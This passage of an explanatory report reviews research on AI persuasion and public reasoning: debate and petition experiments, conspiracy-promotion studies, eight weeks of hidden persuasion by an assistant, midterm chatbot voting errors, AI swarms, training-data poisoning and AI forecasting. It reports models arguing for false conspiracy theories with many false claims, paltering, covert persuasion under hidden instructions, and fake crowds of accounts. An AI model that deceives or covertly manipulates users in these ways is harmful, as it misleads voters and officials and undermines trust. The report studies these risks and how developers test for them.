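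Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the study under the heading "superpersuasion" in the newsletter *Import AI 462* (2026). That label somewhat overstates the result, because AI's effect was clearly larger than that of the best debaters but only about one and a half times as large. Of the people who began by opposing the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the human groups, so even the AI failed to win over about half. Still, anyone with access to these models can now assign the equivalent of a very good debater to each listener, which is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's picture of an army of advocates, at least in text.

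#### From opinions to actions

People may change their answer on a rating scale without acting on their new view. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) therefore tested whether models could persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

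Instructing the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get people to sign, increasing signatures by 16.2 points. A mixture of techniques, including appeals to emotion and help with planning when to act, increased them by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from those who already did. A campaign could therefore benefit from AI by getting its existing supporters to act, even if it changed no one's mind.

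AI was also better at raising money. In the study with professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and AI by about 21p. Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are both easy, so it is unclear whether AI could persuade people to make larger sacrifices.

### How long the change lasts

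Most of the effect fades. One month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments retained 36% to 42% of the original shift. In the election experiments, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' study of human experts. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the same statements again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

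How long persuasion needs to last depends on its purpose. A campaign that reaches voters the day before an election needs its effect to last only until they vote. A government trying to change how a population thinks would have to repeat its message, and researchers know little about the effects of dozens of long persuasive conversations because most experiments have measured only one.

### Does truth have an advantage?

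Finnveden's essay on AI for epistemics, published by Forethought, calls the key quantity asymmetric persuasion. This is how well AI can persuade people of true things relative to how well it can persuade them of anything. If the asymmetry is large, more persuasive AI could leave people better informed. If there is none, the result depends on who uses AI more and for what. Finnveden noted in 2024 that in an early Google DeepMind test called "web of lies", models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones.

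Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* reported another hopeful result that year. People who believed in a conspiracy theory explained their reasons to GPT-4, which answered with specific evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Costello, Rabb and colleagues' *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) applied the method to newer theories.

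These experiments showed that AI could talk people out of false beliefs, but not whether arguing for the truth had made it more persuasive. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. In these, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it, usually with permission to lie. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

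The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale and the share of the model's claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

| Model and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
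| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

When models were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. The standard version of GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, so its safeguards made almost no difference. Participants also rated the models that promoted theories as more informative and less adversarial than those that argued against them. One person's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% during the conversation.

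A single instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the model's persuasive effect by about two-thirds when it promoted a theory, but barely reduced the effect when it argued against one. In some conversations, the model started looking for accurate evidence and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. Even without the instruction, a newer model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory it was asked to promote, and belief fell by 14 points.

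The truthful version of GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by selecting true but misleading facts and leaving out context, a practice known as paltering. Checking claims one at a time would not catch this.

Costello and colleagues also found some asymmetries that did not depend on the model's instructions. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. The person who had reached 99% ended at 10%. But the correction came immediately and named the exact falsehoods, which rarely happens in ordinary life.

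People were also more careful in public than in private. The share willing to post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after people heard the case against it. It rose by only about 9 points after they heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, and that rise could have been due to chance. The posts were only mock ones, but the results suggest that fear of looking foolish somewhat limits the spread of false ideas from person to person, though it doesn't protect someone who acts on a false belief without sharing it.

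#### What listeners can check

Truth may do better when listeners have some knowledge of their own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on hard two-choice questions in areas such as physics, logic and probability. An earlier group had got only 47% of the questions right. When people were never shown the correct answers, an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer won them over 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the wrong assistant 21% of the time and the right one 67%.

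In those experiments, arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Similarly, in the study of human experts, how strongly listeners felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the proportion of the persuader's claims that were false.

Together, the experiments suggest that most of the asymmetry has to come from the model or from outside checks, because listeners supply little of it on unfamiliar subjects. Developers can create an asymmetry with fairly simple methods, but it protects people only from models whose developers have done so and whose operators cannot undo it. It does not protect them from an open model with its safeguards removed. The cabinet in the earlier example would therefore need to know which model produced the case for closing the industry, and under what instructions, before treating a good argument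 as evidence.

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford considers whether persuasion by facts might still be good for public debate, since the side with more evidence would have more facts to use. Stafford also describes a pessimistic alternative, an arms race in which each side collects, distorts or invents facts to feed to its models, but doubts that facts would lose all their value. The experiments are consistent with either outcome, because they show that people are persuaded both by facts and by statements that merely look like facts.

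### Getting people to listen

Almost all of these results come from people who were paid to read long messages from one persuader, usually with no opponent. Voters can ignore a message or hear the other side an hour later. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers should focus more on how many people a message reaches. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of a state's five million voters to have a full conversation with its chatbot, and a tenth of them change their vote. The campaign gains 10,000 votes, or 0.2% of the electorate. If only 40% of those who switched still hold their new view a month later, the gain falls to 4,000 votes, which could change the result only if the election were very close.

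Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot can change people's political views while they use it for their own purposes (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). They built an assistant and gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants' assistants had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used a normal assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

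The single open conversation would have shifted a yes-or-no vote on the policy by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have shifted it by about one, too small to distinguish from zero. A more sensitive measure of attitudes did detect an effect from the hidden persuasion, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The hidden persuasion seldom appeared. After five weeks, only a third of the participants had seen the assistant mention the policy, so the researchers added economic news and topic suggestions to the platform. Even then, four in ten never saw a mention, and the policy came up in only 3.4% of conversations. When it did, the relevant sentences totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings saw the argument more often but were no more persuaded, which suggests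 that brief mentions are weakly persuasive.

Users rated the persuasive assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it, although they sent about as many messages as before. A company whose assistant tried harder to persuade users might change more minds, but it would be more likely to lose customers or get caught.

The experiment probably overstates the risk in some ways, because the researchers chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. It understates the risk in other ways, because the researchers instructed the assistant to be discreet and did not train it to persuade. A company could also slant its assistant's answers over several years instead of eight weeks.

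Political conversations are a small share of what people use AI for. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75%. Because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, even these small shares add up to many conversations.

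#### The 2026 midterms

In *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), CBS News described campaign chatbots that texted voters first, held thousands of conversations in a day, recorded what voters cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, opposed building data centres without local consent and was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign still used the bots to make people feel heard.

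Some people in political texting told NPR (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026) that campaign texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI will not improve. Using AI openly may also count against a campaign. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine either a human campaigner or a chatbot trying to change their opinion, and reports that they penalized both the attempt to persuade them and the use of AI.

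Campaigns' use of these tools, or spending on them, is not evidence that the tools work. To learn whether AI changed any votes in the midterms, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not get the messages. Adverts made with AI also lack the back-and-forth that makes chatbots persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect than a 200-word message from the same model.

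#### The sceptics' case

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier have argued for years that fears about AI and misinformation are exaggerated. Their paper *Misinformation Reloaded?* argues that false content was never scarce. People already see only a tiny fraction of it, and those who seek it out can easily find it, so producing more or better-looking false content will have little effect unless more people want it. Reliable news organisations can also use AI to improve their work.

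Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* adds that people are not very gullible. They compare new claims with what they already believe, consider who is speaking and give most weight to sources they know. Research on the 2016 US election fits this account. It found that Russian social media posts, which many people feared had changed votes, made up a tiny part of what people saw and were not associated with changes in attitudes. Altay discussed these doubts, and the evidence on deepfakes, on the podcast Conspicuous Cognition.

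In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that chatbots can persuade but says a scenario in which they skew election results "isn't even close". Simon worries more that AI will gradually erode trust in institutions.

The field experiment supports the sceptics on elections. Voters have party loyalties and hear from both sides. If both campaigns have equally good chatbots, much of the effect may cancel out. The experiments on conspiracy theories and trust in assistants fit less well with the view that people are good at spotting falsehoods. A sceptic could reply that participants in these experiments could not use the usual defences, such as asking a friend or considering the speaker's reputation.

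The sceptics' case is weakest where people go to AI for answers. A minister who asks an assistant to explain a new technology is already listening, which a campaign's audience often isn't, and may hear no other side. Such conversations are more like the laboratory experiments than like a campaign text. If AI takes over more research, officials will also ask about more things they cannot check, which is where truth had the least advantage. Persuading a few dozen officials would be enough to change a government's policy, without having to reach millions of people.

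### How developers test for manipulation

AI companies disagree about how seriously to treat this risk. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework listed persuasion among the capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm, and its tests included comparing models' arguments with people's replies on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. In April 2025, OpenAI took persuasion off that list and left it to usage policies and rules for model behaviour. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework tracks. It separately assesses how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people who talk to it change their beliefs or choices, since frequent attempts may fail and rare ones may succeed.

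A third kind of test, the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, measures only willingness, meaning whether a model tries to argue for a harmful or false position when asked. Costello and colleagues used it in their conspiracy experiments, where Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations and GPT-5.2 in 21%. It is cheap to run because it needs no human listeners. Since most capable models can persuade, willingness may now be more useful to compare than capability. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared capability instead, testing chatbots from four companies against short videos by human advocates. Velez and colleagues cite it as evidence that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to persuade better than models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

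None of these tests would show that a company had secretly told its chatbot to favour a party. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could look for this by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and watching for political changes in its answers. Hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's answers, but auditors could miss it if the company targeted only certain users.

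Fact-checking can miss paltering, which misleads people with accurate statements. Writing for Forethought, Finnveden suggests letting people discuss a subject with an AI system and then quizzing them on related questions. If they do worse than people who never used it, the system may be misleading them.

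## Distrust, overload and dependence

Public reasoning can fail even if nobody comes to believe something false. People may stop responding to arguments, fail to keep up with events, cut themselves off from other views, or lose the skills they need to judge for themselves.

### When good arguments stop being evidence

The cabinet in the earlier example could learn nothing from a convincing argument, because AI could produce one for false warnings as easily as for true ones. Arguments keep some value if AI is worse at defending falsehoods. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and AI can produce a convincing case for 90% of true claims but only 30% of false ones. On hearing such a case, the listener should raise the estimate to 75%:

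(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If AI could argue convincingly for 60% of false claims, the estimate should rise only to 60%. At 90%, it should stay at 50%.

Listeners who protect themselves in this way also reject sound advice. A minister might receive 100 warnings, half of them true, and act only on those at least 70% likely to be true. If 45 of the true warnings and 15 of the false ones come with a convincing case, a convincing warning is 75% likely to be true, and the minister acts on all 60. If 45 of the false ones are convincing, that likelihood falls to 50%, so the minister acts on none and misses all 50 real dangers, despite having believed nothing false. A tool that exposed two-thirds of the convincing but false cases, and none of the true ones, would bring the number of convincing false warnings back down to 15, and the minister could again act on convincing warnings.

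This stubbornness is rational only if listeners are right about how easily AI can argue for falsehoods, and they have no simple way to check. Someone who assumes 90% when the real figure is 30% will stay at 50% on claims that deserve 75%. In experiments so far, people have made the opposite mistake. Participants in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments changed their beliefs considerably even when the model was free to lie. General stubbornness towards AI arguments is therefore still a prediction, although *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that people often resist new ethical and political views even when they can't think of a counterargument.

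There is better evidence that liars can exploit distrust. Because people know recordings can be faked, someone caught on a genuine one can claim it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, published in the American Political Science Review in 2025. When participants read about a real scandal, the politician kept more support by falsely claiming that the story was misinformation. The claim mostly failed when participants saw video of the scandal, and it did not reduce their general trust in the media. But these experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so video may offer less protection now.

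Some propagandists may even want to be caught. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, points out that news of fake accounts can cause as much confusion as the accounts themselves. People may then accuse genuine users of being bots, which is an easy way to discredit a critic.

Stubborn listeners would be most likely to reject new discoveries, because many sound unlikely at first. If a listener gives an idea a 1% chance of being true, a convincing case should raise that to only about 3%, even if AI can argue convincingly for no more than 30% of false claims. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the truths that AI might uncover to heliocentrism and the theory of evolution, which unsettled the societies that first heard them. They suspect the biggest risk is that institutions won't take such ideas seriously enough, because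 of inertia, vested interests or suspicion of AI.

That is also conjecture. Cryptographers assessed Anthropic's lattice results within weeks, but those results were mathematical, so experts could check them. A discovery about ethics or military strategy would be much easier to ignore.

### Events that outrun understanding

AI will help people process information, but it will also give them more to process. Forethought thinks technology could advance so fast that people couldn't keep up even with the best AI tools. If the number of important reports grew tenfold and AI summaries let an official get through five times as many, the official would cover half as large a share of them as before. Crises and fear would make it harder to think clearly. Anyone with something to hide could add to the load by describing it in dense technical language or by publishing many readable reports about something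 else.

Nobody can observe overload on that scale before an intelligence explosion, but AI tools already have trouble keeping up with ordinary change. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six AI models about voting in ten US states. On four of the questions, more than half of the answers were outdated or wrong, often because the rules had changed. Five of the six models gave an old deadline for Arizona voters to fix a problem with their ballot signature. Every model wrongly answered, in English, Spanish or both, that Pennsylvania officials could reject a postal ballot just because its date was missing or incorrect. A court had ruled against that in 2025.

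These were a few changes to rules that states publish, made over about two years. If laws and technologies changed ten times faster, AI systems that could not find and use current information would fall further behind, and so would the people relying on them.

### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

The same elections provide the best recent evidence on plausible but wrong answers, because researchers were able to use several methods to compare what chatbots told voters with official information.

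- De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 practical questions and five leading ones for each state. In June 2026 they put every question once to each model in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. They compiled correct answers to the practical questions from official sources, used a language model to flag possible errors, and had seven analysts make the final ratings.
- The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county, as described by Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*.
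- Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, tested seven chatbots in October for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR published the results in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises.
- Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about many news topics, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

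| Source | Answers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | 900 English answers to practical questions | 12% outdated or inaccurate, another 16% incomplete |
| Schaul and Duncan | More than 3,000 voter guides | 48% named no congressional district; 22% of the rest named the wrong one |
| Bot Mutiny, summarising NPR | Answers about how, when and where to vote | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate; 5.9% could mislead a voter |
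| Bloomberg Government | Answers about elections | Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error |

The results differ partly because the studies used different methods. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states where errors were likely, such as those with recent rule changes, so their figures probably overstate the national rate. They also reached five of the six models through the developers' programming interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public versions have. Anthropic raised the same objection to the October study, in which Claude was wrong about one time in three and ChatGPT one in ten. The nonprofit replied that it had tested Claude both ways and got similar answers.

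The Post's two percentages imply that about 41% of the guides named the right district, 11% named the wrong one and 48% named none. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, described the result as "a nearly 48-percent error rate", which counts the missing answers as errors and leaves out the wrong answers. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors only because they usually didn't name a district.

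Some errors came from AI-generated web pages. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district after citing a website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself to the Post as "just a guy with a laptop," was surprised that ChatGPT had used it.

The answer also depends on how a voter phrases the question. In Utah, a postal ballot that is missing the voter's four-digit identification number can still be counted if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Only 4 of 36 answers mentioned it when they asked three broader questions about postal voting. A voter who has never heard of the rule would have no reason to ask about it directly.

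Answers to practical questions were also worse in Spanish, with 55% accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. Most of the gap came from missing details, such as a deadline, which are hard for a voter to notice. Forum AI reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried mistakes, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

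Chatbots did much better against well-known falsehoods. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about claims such as noncitizen voting, the models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and endorsed it in about 1%. They were less reliable on vaguer claims that journalists had not thoroughly debunked, and the researchers did not test long conversations in which a user keeps pressing the claim.

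Better data may also help. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a 2024 experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, some of whom used an AI guide based on information from the nonpartisan site Ballotpedia. Those who used the guide chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than voters who used their usual sources did. They also rated the guide as accurate, but the other studies suggest that such ratings are a poor test of accuracy. OpenAI and Anthropic announced partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information, but the Post still found serious errors.

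The number of voters affected depends on how many ask chatbots about voting. The Post cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. Wilkins cites an October survey by the Pew Research Center in which only 8% of voters said they had used a chatbot for this. The wording may explain part of the gap, since "AI" could include the summaries above search results. If 8% of voters each asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, about one voter in 200 would get a misleading answer. That could matter in a close race, but it would not be a breakdown in public knowledge.

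### Closed bubbles and artificial crowds

Forethought also worries about people who get nearly all their information through AI systems that filter it. Social media users today still see opposing views, even if they only complain about them. Someone whose AI assistant chose and summarised everything might rarely see them. Colleagues and friends tend to be in similar information bubbles, so an organisation could end up with a distorted picture of the world even if it never adopted these systems.

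Most people are far from this. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in an August 2025 survey of 5,153 American adults, 9% got news from chatbots at least sometimes and 75% never did. In another Pew poll, covered in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, only 1% turned to a chatbot first for breaking news, while 36% went to their preferred news organisation. But people can also use an AI filter without looking for one. According to a figure cited by De la Fuente and colleagues, 60% of Americans say they read AI-generated search summaries.

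Early signs suggest that chatbots adapt political information to the person asking. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion, used AI to find the school board candidates closest to his values, and friends who knew local politics agreed with his choices. Rand still warned that AI tends to mirror users' biases and describe candidates from the voter's point of view (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). NPR asked five chatbots for voting advice while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative in New York. All five refused at first, but after two or three more prompts, four gave the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates that suited their stated views. This was a small test, and a voter may well want such a list, which creates a bubble only if the voter never hears the case for other candidates.

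Artificial crowds could mislead people about what others think. Schroeder and colleagues describe "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. Suppose 60 real people in an online group are evenly divided on an issue, and one operator adds 40 accounts that all take the same side. 70% of the group will then appear to take that side. People who follow the majority may change their minds, and even those who don't will be wrong about what the other members believe. Combining many people's judgements works well only if each person judges independently, and the 40 accounts all express one operator's position. Swarms could also harass journalists and politicians until they withdrew from public life, which would remove useful voices without persuading anyone.

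Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there is still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence campaigns at scale. They expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and AI supplying volume and translation. Their paper concerns Africa. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that 36% of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025. Low internet use limits a swarm's direct reach, but those online include many journalists, officials and politicians. If these people mistake an artificial consensus for public opinion, they may pass it on by radio or word of mouth, and an online correction may never reach those who hear it.

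Swarms could also help harmful ideas to evolve. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that some belief systems protect themselves by telling followers to ignore or reinterpret contrary evidence. AI could search for such ideas deliberately. A swarm might try thousands of versions of a message and copy the ones people share most, without anyone checking whether they were true. The idea that an ideology could be designed this way is still conjecture, although each step resembles ordinary advert testing.

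Propagandists may also try to influence AI training data. The 2025 paper on swarms describes the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people read, apparently so that developers will collect them as training data. De la Fuente and colleagues found no sign in the chatbots' citations that anyone had successfully manipulated their training data on US elections. But reliable material on that subject is plentiful, and they warn that less visible civic topics may be more vulnerable.

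### Losing the skill to judge

Forethought raises the possibility that people who let AI do their thinking will get worse at thinking for themselves. Experiments and clinical data on narrower skills already offer some support for this.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI. When the researchers took the chatbot away, they scored 17% lower on an exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, instead of full answers, largely avoided this harm, which was a failure to learn a new skill rather than the loss of an existing one.

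Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel at four clinics. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced an AI detection tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

Neither study measured political judgement, but they suggest that how people use AI matters, and that the loss may not be obvious until the AI is unavailable or wrong. A ministry whose analysts had relied on AI for years might still have people officially responsible for checking the AI's advice, but they might no longer be able to.

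Relying on others can be reasonable. Most people have never verified that the Earth goes around the Sun, but they are right to trust the astronomers who have, because many astronomers work independently and would gain by exposing a mistake. But if everyone who could check an AI system's answer used the same system to do so, their agreement would add little evidence that the answer was correct.

### Could shared standards collapse?

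*Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, a post responding to MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that they underestimate how badly these failures could combine. It defines epistemic collapse as a systemic breakdown in how humanity decides what is true. People would disagree about both the facts and what counts as evidence, so the tools meant to settle disputes would fail too.

On this view, fact-checks work only among people who accept the same kinds of evidence. An intelligence explosion leaves forecasters little time to build a track record. Users whose beliefs are under attack may prefer an AI system that comforts them to one that tells them the truth. Some people would accept whatever AI told them, others would reject it all, and most would swing between the two. The post adds that people who refused to enhance their brains might understand the world too poorly to take part in decisions about it.

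The author later added a note calling much of the post's language "overly dramatic and not carefully reasoned enough". In it, the author put 30% confidence in the post's specific claims but 70% in some form of collapse during an intelligence explosion. The two figures are compatible because a collapse could happen in some other way. But if the specific claims are probably wrong, they don't support the 70% much. In March 2026 the author added that society would probably avoid collapse if it managed to adopt the tools Forethought proposed.

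A reader replying to the post questions whether people would lose trust in everything. Scientists may revise their theories of causality or consciousness without affecting how anyone follows politics, and the reader sees no clear reason why people would ignore a forecaster that kept being right. The reader adds that people are freest to hold wild beliefs when those beliefs don't affect their lives, so someone can be wrong for decades about the age of the Earth but not about which side of the road to drive on.

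This fits Forethought's view that public reasoning has a floor because events and outside reports expose some lies, but that AI could lower that floor. The people spreading distortions might be harmed too, since their own AI systems could learn from the polluted information. Or they might keep good information for themselves and leave everyone else confused.

The midterm studies suggest that shared standards still hold where there is an official answer. Researchers could identify the chatbots' errors, publish them and get some companies to respond. Amazon, for example, stopped Alexa from making voter guides after the Post contacted it. A voter who turned up on the wrong day would also quickly discover the mistake. All shared standards would collapse only if such checks failed too, and a 70% probability seems too high for that.

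A partial breakdown is more plausible. It would affect questions where mistakes take years to show, such as whether an AI system is safe to put in charge of research or whether digital minds deserve rights. An intelligence explosion would force governments to answer many such questions. Governments could lose any common way to settle these questions while still agreeing on matters like election dates.

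## Tools for forecasting and seeing what is going on

Much of the work on AI for epistemics starts with forecasting because anyone can score a forecast of a dated event once the date arrives. Developers can use the scores to train better tools, and a minister who cannot follow a tool's reasoning can at least look up its record. Philosophy and strategy rarely allow such checks. A dispute about whether an AI system is safe can also go on for years, because events may never settle it.

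The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing the forecasts of human experts in the 1980s. Respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going, so he collected predictions that could later be checked against events. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people with unusually accurate records, whom he called superforecasters. Harford adds that experts and language models are both good at making a view sound plausible, and that a resolved forecast provides evidence that doesn't depend on how the view sounds.

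### From a vague question to a probability

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes "ambient superforecasting", which would make a well-founded probability as easy to get as a search result. An energy minister, for example, could type in "Will the new data centres cause power cuts?" and get a probability back.

The tool first turns the question into several precise ones. One might be, "Will the grid operator disconnect any households for lack of generating capacity between 1 December and 28 February?" Another might be whether the operator will issue three or more capacity warnings. Neither is quite what the minister meant. For example, the operator could avoid disconnecting households by paying factories to shut down, so the minister may want to choose or reword the questions.

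The tool then looks for reference classes, meaning groups of similar past cases. Households lost power in one of the country's last 30 winters, or about 3%. That winter was one of five that began with little spare capacity, as this winter will, which suggests a 20% chance of cuts. Five cases are very few, so the tool adds 25 similar winters in neighbouring countries, three of which had cuts. That makes four in 30, or 13%.

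Next, the tool gathers evidence about this particular winter. A large power station will close in October, which raises the risk, but half the data centres are behind schedule, which lowers it. The tool repeats the whole analysis five times, gets 9%, 11%, 12%, 14% and 20%, and takes the middle figure, 12%.

Finally, the tool explains its answer, telling the minister that the chance of cuts is about one in eight, that the October closure matters most, and that the tool has a good record on electricity questions but almost no record on data centres. It should also note that the forecast covers power cuts from any cause, while the minister asked about cuts caused by data centres.

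Existing systems do much of this. Cassi, one of the strongest, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, discards what is irrelevant or outdated, and has several models forecast before another model weighs their reasoning. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publicly presents probabilities and reasons from three AI forecasting companies alongside the forecasts of experts and an online community.

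### How to score a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Someone who knew only that it rains on 30% of days could forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, without helping anyone decide on which days to take an umbrella.

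The Brier score also rewards forecasts for being informative. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.16 (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64). Exaggerating to 100% or hedging at 60% would worsen the expected score to 0.20.

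The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so higher is better. An 80% forecast that comes true scores −0.22, and a 50% forecast scores −0.69. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score when something happens that a forecaster had almost ruled out. If a disaster happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity. The logarithmic score is therefore better for identifying tools that give too little probability to unlikely catastrophes.

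Forecasting scores depend on how hard the questions were, so they are most useful for comparing forecasters who answered the same ones. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's human forecasters with prices on a betting market the day before the US midterms. Over 16 races, the forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 and the market 0.101, with Alaska still undecided. In Ohio, the forecasters gave the winning Democrat an 85% chance, while market prices implied 74%, for scores of 0.02 and 0.07. The forecasters were also more confident than the market in the Democrats who won in Iowa, Kansas and Michigan, so they may have made one good judgement about the national mood rather than several separate ones.

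### How well AI forecasts

In September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In August, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

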